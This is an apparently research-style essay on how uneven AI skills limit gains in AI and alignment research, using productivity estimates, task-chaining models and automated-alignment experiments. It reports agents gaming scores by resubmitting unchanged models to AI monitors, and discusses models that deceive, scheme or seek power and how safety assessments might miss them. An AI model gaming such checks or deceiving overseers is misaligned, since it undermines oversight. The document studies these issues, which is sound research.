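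The estimates differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as it got cheaper, which suggests that compute was replacing labour. But their largest models grew so quickly that each experiment at that scale became more expensive, even relative to wages. Spending a growing share on something as it gets more expensive suggests that labour can't replace it.

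We can't tell from the data which estimate is better. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption gives every company the same number of frontier-scale experiments in every year, which is a serious problem for an estimate of how companies respond to changes in the price of those experiments. The first estimate uses better data, but if its model were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result.

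Whether AI could make its own progress explosive without more hardware depends partly on how well labour can substitute for compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the two are poor substitutes, this is possible only if discoveries make later discoveries easy enough that human researchers could have produced an explosion too. They find that condition fairly implausible.

### From inputs to skills

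All these estimates concern amounts of labour and compute, not an AI's skills, so an exponent of −0.2 doesn't show how far good coding can make up for poor judgement. A company can run ten copies of a model, but if the model has poor judgement, all ten may choose the same bad experiment.

The same arithmetic applies when a skill's effect can be expressed as time saved. Speeding up one kind of work helps less as that work takes up less of the total, so a coding improvement that was valuable last year may help little this year. As the similar figures for ten times the labour show, early gains may look much the same whether a weak skill will later limit progress to twice the old pace or to thirty times. People therefore can't safely infer the limit from early gains.

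Skill can also reduce the compute that research needs, because a researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. The Forethought note cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the top employee instead of the median one. The survey is small and measures only opinion, but if the guess is even roughly right, an AI with mediocre judgement would be much less useful for research than its speed suggests.

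### Reorganising the work

Amdahl's law treats the division of work as fixed, but people can reorganise a project around what AI does well. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can make sense to give AI a step that people do better.

In their model, a person can do a step by hand or give it to AI and check the result. If one attempt takes time t to set up and check, and succeeds with probability q, the expected time is t/q, because the person repeats the attempt until it works. A person can also give AI several consecutive steps and check only the last one. If setting up and checking that last step takes time t, the expected time for the whole chain is t/(q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ). The success rates multiply, as in the O-ring model, but each attempt needs one check instead of n.

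One of their examples has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Setting up and checking AI | AI success rate | Expected time with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If we judge each step separately, a person should do the first two and AI the third, for a total of 35.4 units of work. Giving all three to AI and checking only the final result takes 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 units. The AI is bad at the second step, but letting it try avoids 25 units of work on the first.

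Doing everything by hand takes 39 units. If AI did only the third step, and did it instantly, the project would still take 31 units, so the speed-up couldn't exceed 1.26. The chain achieves a speed-up of 2.5. The weak skill cuts the share of attempts that succeed from 86% to 26%, which makes the AI retry more often but doesn't stop the work.

The advantage of checking the whole chain over the step-by-step division depends on retries taking little work and on the final check catching mistakes from every earlier step. It would disappear if checking the whole chain took 9.1 units instead of 4. Software often meets these conditions, since a program that fails its tests can be discarded. Research meets them less often, because a badly chosen question can lead to a correct answer that nobody needs, and checking the answer won't reveal the mistake.

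The order of the steps also matters, even when the AI's skills stay the same. Suppose a workflow has two steps that take 8 units each by hand. AI succeeds on them 70% of the time, and each attempt takes 6 units to check. Two other steps take 6 units each by hand, and AI succeeds on them only 30% of the time. If the two kinds alternate, the best plan is to do everything by hand, which takes 28 units. If the two easier steps are next to each other, AI can do them as a chain, and the total falls to 24.2 units.

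Better AI may therefore have no effect until it crosses a threshold. When the easier steps are grouped together, raising the success rate on each from 60% to 62% is enough to make the chain worthwhile. A company could see almost no benefit from several improvements and then reorganise its work after a small one.

Demirer and colleagues found patterns consistent with the model in data on occupations and on how people use Anthropic's models. The steps AI does are next to each other more often than chance would predict, and AI is more likely to do a given kind of step when it also does the steps around it. They had to use a language model to order the tasks for many occupations, but they got similar results with business processes documented by practitioners. These results are good evidence that the arrangement of work affects where people use AI, but they don't measure how much faster the work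 becomes.

### Staff productivity and research progress

AI companies are a good place to test the weakest-link and additive models, because their staff use AI heavily and their products partly reflect their research progress. Researchers can compare how much more productive AI makes the staff with how much faster the research advances.

The evidence on productivity is weak. The LessWrong user wunan cites an Anthropic system card (the report that accompanies a new model) in which heavy users of AI estimated how much it raised their output. The median estimate was 2 times and the mean was over 3 times. wunan doubts these figures because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and also concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty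 of getting calibrated answers.

METR's *Notes* records Anthropic's report that contributors merge 8 times as much code per day as they did before AI. If every project needed fixed amounts of coding and other work, and coding had taken half their time, code output could at most have doubled. An eightfold rise would require coding to have taken at least 87.5% of their time. So either coding took up nearly all of their time, or they now use more code for each result.

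Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's productivity. Others at METR disagree. Much of the extra code could be worth less than the old code, for example if staff test many more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

Even a real gain in productivity raises progress by less if compute stays fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. This is a weighted geometric mean, so there is no ceiling, but the returns to labour diminish:

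| Gain in labour | Gain in progress with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times |
| 8 times | 3.1 times |

Doubling progress through labour alone would take a 3.5-fold gain in productivity.

METR's October assessment of Anthropic measured progress more directly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other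 companies' models.

A doubling fits the surveys fairly well, but their range is wide enough to fit many other models too. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a speed-up of about 2 from extra labour rules out the strongest bottleneck views, such as an exponent of −1 with equal weights, under which progress could at most double. He adds that compute could still become a bottleneck a little later, which he always considered the most plausible version. If the true speed-up were nearer 1.4, or if much of it came from something other than labour, it would not rule out even the strongest views.

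METR tentatively credited about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. Tadepalli points out that companies also use compute for research experiments, and that Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more of it as AI made its researchers more productive. Counting that extra compute separately brings AI's share below 50%. Roughly, if labour and research compute grow in step, labour accounts for 55% of their joint effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

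If progress did double, attributing 80% of the increase to AI labour would mean that AI labour alone made progress 1.8 times as fast, and attributing 44% would mean about 1.4 times. The disagreement is partly about whether to credit AI labour with gains that also depended on compute. AI labour may be the reason the company bought the compute, but that labour would have achieved less without the compute.

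Both figures would be too high if the acceleration came from a new training method. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. AI agents weren't good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so Anthropic's could have come from making the same change in training later. Epoch AI also found that an earlier acceleration across several measures coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

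That explanation is worth taking seriously because it needs no contribution from AI labour. But it doesn't directly address METR's internal evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met it. A reasonable reading of the public evidence is that AI labour probably sped up Anthropic's research noticeably in 2026, but by less than its staff's coding output suggests. A precise share isn't yet available.

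### The faster fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's data seem at first to show a much larger acceleration. In November, its chief scientist published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training, so lower is better. The models were tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had held back from training.

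*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses are measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year in the first period and at a rate of about 17% a year in the second.

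This doesn't mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as productive. The ratio is large partly because loss had barely moved before. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more capable. Most of that improvement came from later training. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which adds Anthropic's own loss curve, also stresses that loss leaves this stage out.

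Measurement problems could also explain some of the change. Mowshowitz reports concerns that OpenAI may not have adjusted for a change in how its models split text into tokens, and that the shape of the curve might be an artefact. He doubts that the shape is an artefact, but OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of held-out data.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation based on human work. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have made rapid gains by applying that research and using compute it previously couldn't use well. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but the explanation fits the timing, and anyone who credits the change to AI needs evidence against it.

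AI labour probably helped, since OpenAI's staff were using capable coding agents by then, but its contribution to the sevenfold figure could have been large or very small. The loss curve isn't enough to measure that contribution without records of which improvements lowered the loss, who or what found them, and how much compute each one used.

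## What AI does in alignment research when its skills are uneven

An alignment project often starts with a vague worry, for example that a model might deceive its users. Someone has to decide that the worry deserves attention, turn it into a testable question, and design and run experiments. Some projects also need mathematical proofs. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about how the model will behave outside the experiments. AI now matches or beats experts at some of this work and is clearly worse at the rest. How much its strengths can make up for its weaknesses depends mostly on how easily people can check the results.

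### Designing and running experiments

AI is strongest at carrying out experiments. METR (2026) found that where progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but that they are significantly weaker at strategic judgement. In March 2026, the alignment researcher David Africa forecast in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI would do nearly all the well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months.

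*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the skill of designing experiments separately from the skill of coding them. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent implemented the experiments for every participant. Participants were compared on how much computing time they needed to reach a given score on eight AI research tasks. At least two human experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt served as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt.

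Good experimental design can therefore make up for scarce computing time, at least on tasks like these, which have clear scores and quick feedback. The models' efficiency relative to the experts, meaning how soon they reach a good result, has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave every participant the research problem, so the tasks didn't test whether a model can choose one.

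### Choosing which questions to study

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to that choice. Models had to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, in 92 pairs where experienced researchers had a strong preference. The paper estimates that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so even that result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

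Models at the frontier on other tests, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to chance on this one. Their skill at running experiments hasn't given them the researchers' sense of which experiments are worth running. Researchers can be wrong about which projects will succeed, though, so a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily choosing badly.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that an AI might make up for a lack of research taste by trying a great many ideas. It describes a trial in April on training a strong model with a weaker model as its teacher. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could do. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

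Anthropic also tried the best method on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. It found no statistically significant improvement, although it tested only that one method.

Making many attempts helps an AI choose a method because a score shows which methods worked. It helps much less with choosing a problem, since no comparable score shows whether the problem was worth solving. Before the April trial, people deliberately chose a problem with a single, objective measure of success.

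### Anthropic's automated researchers

In August 2026, a broader experiment tested whether AI could find ways to fix several kinds of misbehaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to retrain small open models with ten alignment failures:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals
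- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in material the model reads
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. An AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and shared its score with the others.

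Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed, and then took the geometric mean of the results. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps would score 40%, although the ordinary average would be 57%. A method scored zero if it failed to raise the model's score on even one benchmark, so the agents had to improve the model on all of them. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

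The agents made progress on all ten failures, and their top-ranked method for each one also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also reduced nearly all the failures in audits with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new scenarios to provoke bad behaviour.

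For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

The comparison favours the agents because they could see their scores and try again, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. This matters a lot because on three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. A second attempt might have fixed some of these failures. One researcher's proposal described its training settings as starting values to tune.

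The AI figure is also the highest score among about 150 methods, so it probably includes some luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores with random errors of 3 percentage points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. An error of that size couldn't explain the difference on deception, but it could matter where the results were closer.

Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, for these reasons. They also tested whether the agents did better when a person set the research direction. In 30 runs, the agents started from a researcher's idea, which they could develop or abandon, and in another 30 they chose their own starting point. The two groups did about equally well. Both had read the same literature, so this doesn't show that the agents needed no human ideas. Once people had set up the problem, the agents' ability to invent and test methods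 largely made up for the lack of a human research direction.

Before the agents started, people still had to choose the ten failures, select and check the benchmarks, and decide which tests to hide. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on one of the other two, and it widened the gap on the other by 12%. The agents were as good at experiments as before, but the narrower measure led them to a method that didn't solve the wider problem.

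Even the full set of benchmarks missed some side effects. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but the methods still passed because the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The later title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes the result better because it limits the claim to failures that people already know how to measure.

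Another test was closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating data to train an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the audit covered only the same ten failures.

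### When one good attempt is enough

The agents in these experiments could succeed despite many bad ideas because they needed only one good one. The same is true of mathematics, Coey's example of a field where one success is enough. If an AI has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on each independent attempt, 300 attempts give it a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a mathematician or a proof-checking program can discard the rest.

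This depends on the check being very accurate. Suppose a share p of the AI's answers are right, the check accepts all of those, and it also accepts a share f of the wrong answers. The share of accepted answers that are right is:

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)f)

For an AI that is right 1% of the time, this gives:

| Wrong answers that pass the check | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
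| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |

An AI that is usually wrong is still very useful if a perfect check filters its answers, but if the check lets through 5% of wrong answers, most of the answers that pass are false. Making more attempts doesn't change that proportion.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months in 2026, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four. The number of attempts alone doesn't explain this. People used Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, and Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) notes that it was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. When results are quick to check, one strong skill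 can achieve a lot, but it still has to be strong enough to give each attempt a realistic chance of success.

Progress in mathematics has also made some forecasts about alignment out of date. In March, Africa tentatively estimated that well-defined theoretical work might lag 6 to 12 months behind experimental work. The best models then solved about half the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and he took this as a sign that well-defined theory was about as hard for AI as open-ended engineering. Later in the year, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported scores of 87% on those three tiers and 88% on a revised version of the fourth and hardest tier.

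The difficulty of finding proofs should therefore slow alignment theory less than it used to. But the famous open problems in mathematics were already stated precisely, and mathematicians had agreed over decades that they mattered. Alignment researchers have far fewer problems like these. An AI might prove that a method for supervising other AIs works under certain assumptions, and a program could check the proof, but someone would still have to judge whether real models satisfy those assumptions.

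### Turning a vague concern into a precise question

Africa thinks this step, which he calls formalisation, is the main thing holding back most of his team's research. For example, researchers who worry that a model might only pretend to share their goals have to define such pretence well enough to test for it, and be confident that the test measures the right thing. An AI can suggest twenty definitions, but a person still has to recognise the one that captures the concern. Africa expected this help to make formalisation perhaps twice as productive, with no dramatic change within 18 months, though he admitted the quantitative evidence was thin.

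Better evidence has since come from *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), which combined three tests of reasoning about questions that experiments can't easily settle. The tests cover judging philosophical arguments, holding logically consistent beliefs, and reasoning about decisions that involve predictions of one's own behaviour. In August, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to reach the ceiling on judging arguments in about a year.

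If that trend continues, Africa's forecast may be too pessimistic. But judging an existing argument is easier than finding the right definition of a new problem, so a model could do very well on the index and still be poor at formalisation.

Skill at experiments only slightly offsets this weakness. Experiments can expose a bad definition, as the hidden benchmarks did for the prompt-injection method, but somebody first has to think of a test that the definition would fail. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents have nothing to improve against if a failure is new or rare and has no benchmark.

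In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) groups the design of measures with conceptual research, even though experimenters usually do this work too. He argues that good measures matter more when automated experiments are abundant. Africa similarly expects senior researchers with good judgement to become more valuable as experiments get cheaper. Both arguments imply that these skills don't simply add up, because under an additive rule the value of good measures or good judgement wouldn't depend on how many experiments AI could run.

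The choice of rule also affects forecasts of which research AI will speed up. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* scores ten research areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as how easy it is to verify progress, and takes a weighted average. Building tools around AI agents comes first with 7.4, and alignment theory comes last with 4.0. Alignment theory gets 72% of its points from one factor, its low need for computing power, and scores only 1.4 for the quality of feedback.

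In a weighted average, cheap computing can make up for having almost no way to tell whether the research is succeeding. With a weighted geometric mean of the same scores, alignment theory drops to 2.7, while agent tools stay at about 7.3. So the forecast that AI will speed up most capabilities research before safety research looks stronger for alignment theory if one factor can't easily make up for another. The scores are rough judgements by one person and several language models.

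### Judging what the results mean

A flawed judgement at the end of a project can undo all the work before it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) makes the most detailed case for this. It considers a programme in which AI agents help to produce an overall safety assessment of the next model, an estimate of the probability that the model isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. The paper argues that this assessment could be convincing but badly wrong even if none of the agents attempts sabotage.

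Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can reliably tell whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criterion. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as recognising a bus in a picture. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Deciding how much an honesty test shows about a much more capable model may be one of these dangerous tasks, because nobody can safely give that model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does.

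Training on human approval can make the remaining errors harder to find. If reviewers penalise the mistakes they notice, an AI learns to avoid those and keeps making the ones they miss. In the formula for accepted answers, this raises f, the share of wrong answers that pass the check. AI mistakes can also differ from human ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model in the experiment that it is being tested.

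Even if every individual result is correct, people can combine the results badly. Suppose ten papers each make it twice as likely that a model is safe, relative to the chance that it is scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose they all rely on one assumption, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong and the papers are worthless. The probability of scheming is then about 5%, roughly fifty times as high:

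0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

An AI that is excellent at experiments could write a thousand more papers with the same assumption, and the probability would stay at about 5%. Copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions because they have the same training. A different kind of evidence would help much more, but it takes judgement to recognise that the existing papers share a weakness.

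In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose mistakes like these, but in alignment, a company might release a misaligned model before anyone finds the error. The main reply, which Africa attributes to Carlsmith, is that evidence from several independent methods could make a safety assessment reliable without anyone having to follow a superhuman argument. The disagreement is largely about how independent those methods would be. Bowkis and colleagues establish that good experiments can't guarantee a sound assessment, but they don't measure how often hidden errors occur, so they haven't shown that automated research will usually produce an unsound one.

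### What human colleagues add

An AI with uneven skills becomes useful much sooner because people can supply the skills it lacks. For example, a project might take researchers 100 hours, half of it spent on experiments. One AI cuts the experimental work to 5 hours of supervision but can't help with anything else. A second AI does the same and also halves the time it takes to make the question precise, which is about the improvement Africa expects.

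| Work | Hours without AI | With AI for experiments | With help on formalisation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Making it precise | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Experiments | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Judging the results | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 45 |

Help with experiments saves 45 hours and help with formalisation saves another 10, for a total of 55. Neither saving depends on the AI's ability to judge the results, because a person does that. The additive rule is therefore a reasonable approximation for an assistant, and the AI's weakest skill limits only how much work people can hand over.

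Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods on a scale people can't match, and people refine what the agents find. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the LessWrong user frmsaul (2026) similarly suggests giving AI the tasks with a score to improve, so that researchers have more time to study threats, design new measures and interpret surprising results.

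The extra judgement can also come from another AI. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a model trained to make better decisions during long tasks advised the agent doing the work and raised its success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%. The agent evidently had practical skills that it had been wasting by making poor decisions. But that training used records of which decisions had turned out well, and researchers don't have such records for the hardest judgements in alignment.

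As AI output grows, researchers' time becomes the limit. By Amdahl's law, even instant experiments would only double the speed of the project in the table if researchers still had to do the other 50 hours of work. AI can also add to their work by producing more results to review. A team with 40 hours a week for reviewing can review 20 results carefully, at two hours each. If its agents produce 200 results a week, the team can carefully review a tenth of them or spend 12 minutes on each.

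In its April trial, Anthropic suggested that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. In the August experiment, the agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could have checked by rerunning them. The short papers made the methods easier for people to understand, and AI monitors did much of the checking. The monitors found cheating in 2.4% of the cases, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Automated checks work well for known kinds of cheating, but they can't replace human review if the AI monitor misses the same problems as the AI researcher.

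### When the organisation is the bottleneck

Some of the limits come from how organisations work. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, criticises the idea that alignment research will automatically speed up as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. Some forecasters who hold that idea expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that structural barriers are the main bottleneck and that useful automation depends on building institutional capacity.

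That is plausible over such a short period. A company can give agents access to a new model in a day, but it might need months to hire reviewers, agree on what evidence would delay a release, and give someone the authority to delay it. According to Africa, Anthropic thought a lack of context and tools still kept AI from doing more of its staff's work, so its teams were writing shared documents and building tools for the agents.

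The title still goes too far if it means that intelligence isn't a bottleneck at all. Better organisation wouldn't have made the models in the *TASTE* test much better at judging proposals. Institutional capacity is better seen as one more thing research needs, alongside the AI's skills and the researchers' time. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* suggests that a company could use this capacity to apply each new model to safety research for a month before using the model to improve capabilities. That would help only if the safety researchers had projects and tools ready.

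### Assistance and full automation

Bowkis and colleagues describe how the division of work between people and AI agents might shift. In an early stage, agents run experiments and improve scores, while people set the research directions and decide whether the evidence is good enough. In a later stage, agents invent the measures, propose new lines of research and increasingly write the safety assessments. People then act more like a funding body that reviews applications. A flaw in a measure invented by an agent would carry over into all later research that uses it.

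Without people to make up for the AI's weaker skills, its weakest skill matters much more. Suppose it does sound work 60% of the time when choosing questions, 50% when making them precise, 95% when running experiments and 40% when judging results. If these are independent and a project needs all four, 11% of its projects are sound. Perfect experiments would raise that only to 12%, whereas raising its judgement of results to 80% would double it to 23%. The AI would also have trouble telling which projects are sound, since that takes judgement, its weakest skill.

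Assistance and full automation therefore need separate rules and separate usefulness thresholds. An AI with excellent experimental skills and poor judgement can pass the threshold for assistance, as long as enough capable people work with it. Full automation, as in Carlsmith's "alignment MVP", follows the all-needed rule. The August experiment is strong evidence that AI has passed the assistance threshold for failures people can already measure. It is much weaker evidence about the full automation threshold, because people did the parts of the work where AI is weakest.

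## The shape of the region under each pair of rules

Suppose a system's research usefulness and danger both depend on the same two skills, coding and planning, each scored from 0 to 1. Each system is then a point in a square, with coding along the bottom edge and planning up the side. Systems equally good at both lie on the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. Let the usefulness threshold be 0.5 and the danger threshold 0.7.

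| Rule | Manageable systems | Area | Useful systems | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-needed | An L-shape: everything except a square in the top right corner | 0.91 | A square in the top right corner | 0.25 |
| Additive | Everything below a slanting line across the top right corner | 0.82 | Everything above the line from the top left corner to the bottom right | 0.50 |
| Any-one | A square in the bottom left corner | 0.49 | Everything except a square in the bottom left corner | 0.75 |

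If danger needs both skills, only systems that score at least 0.7 in each are dangerous. They fill a square with sides of 0.3, which leaves a safe area of 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. If danger is the average of the two skills, a system is dangerous when its scores add up to at least 1.4. These systems fill a triangle with two sides of 0.6, which leaves a safe area of 1 − 0.6²/2 = 0.82. If either skill is enough for danger, a safe system must score below 0.7 in both, so the safe area is 0.7² = 0.49.

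Schools that select gifted students also have to choose a rule for combining test scores. *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems* compares "and", "or" and "mean" rules, including their effect on how many students a school identifies. If students' scores on two tests were spread evenly over the unit square and the threshold were 0.5, the "and" rule would select 25% of students, the "mean" rule 50% and the "or" rule 75%.

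### The nine overlaps

Overlapping the two shapes gives the area of the useful-but-manageable region for each pair of rules:

| | Danger all-needed | Danger additive | Danger any-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research all-needed | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Research additive | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Research any-one | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

In six of these cases, every dangerous system is also useful, so the area is the useful area minus the dangerous area. For example, if research is additive and danger needs both skills, the area is 0.50 − 0.09 = 0.41. In the other three cases, some dangerous systems aren't useful, so the area has to be measured directly. If research needs both skills and either is enough for danger, both scores must be between 0.5 and 0.7, which gives 0.2² = 0.04. The other two regions are right triangles with two sides of 0.4, so each has an area of 0.08.

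The 0.04 region is a small square in the middle of the diagonal, so a developer has to keep the two skills within 0.2 of each other. In the opposite corner of the table, most of the 0.66 region is well away from the diagonal, and it includes a system with a perfect score in coding and zero in planning.

The areas never increase from left to right or decrease from top to bottom. The same would be true of the number of real systems in each region, however unevenly they were spread over the square. A system's average skill is never below its lowest skill or above its highest. So a system that is useful under the all-needed rule is also useful under the other two, and a system that is manageable under the any-one rule is also manageable under the other two.

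An AI that assists human researchers, and could cause a catastrophe only by carrying out a whole plan alone, is closest to the 0.41 case. If the AI has to replace the researchers instead, the area falls to 0.16. If a single skill is also enough for catastrophe, the area falls to 0.04.

### When danger comes first

Now swap the thresholds, so that a system is dangerous at 0.5 but not useful until it passes 0.7. No even system can be both useful and manageable, because its combined level is the same under every rule and would have to be above 0.7 and below 0.5. Six of the nine regions disappear. The other three survive:

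| Research | Danger | Area | Example (coding, planning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-one | All-needed | 0.30 | (0.9, 0.4) |
| Any-one | Additive | 0.09 | (0.8, 0.1) |
| Additive | All-needed | 0.01 | (0.98, 0.46) |

In the last example, the system is useful because its skills average 0.72, and manageable because its weaker skill is 0.46. An uneven system can therefore be both useful and manageable when no system with equal skills can, but only if strengths make up for weaknesses more readily in research than in danger.

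How uneven the two skills must be depends on the rules. A system's usefulness has to exceed its danger by more than 0.2, the distance between the thresholds. If research follows the any-one rule and danger the all-needed rule, the skills must differ by more than 0.2. In the other two surviving cases they must differ by more than 0.4, because one of the rules uses the average, which is halfway between the two skills.

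If the danger threshold falls further while the usefulness threshold stays at 0.7, the 0.01 region disappears when the danger threshold reaches 0.4, and the 0.09 region disappears when it reaches 0.35. The 0.30 region shrinks but lasts until the danger threshold reaches zero.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* supports aiming for uneven skills in AIs that would take over safety research. It argues that such an AI needn't be superhuman at every skill, because its strengths can compensate for its weaknesses. Making it extremely superhuman at a few useful skills might speed up the work considerably without increasing the risk as much. But Redwood Research expects that another skill would usually become the bottleneck soon afterwards, which limits how much the AI's strengths can compensate.

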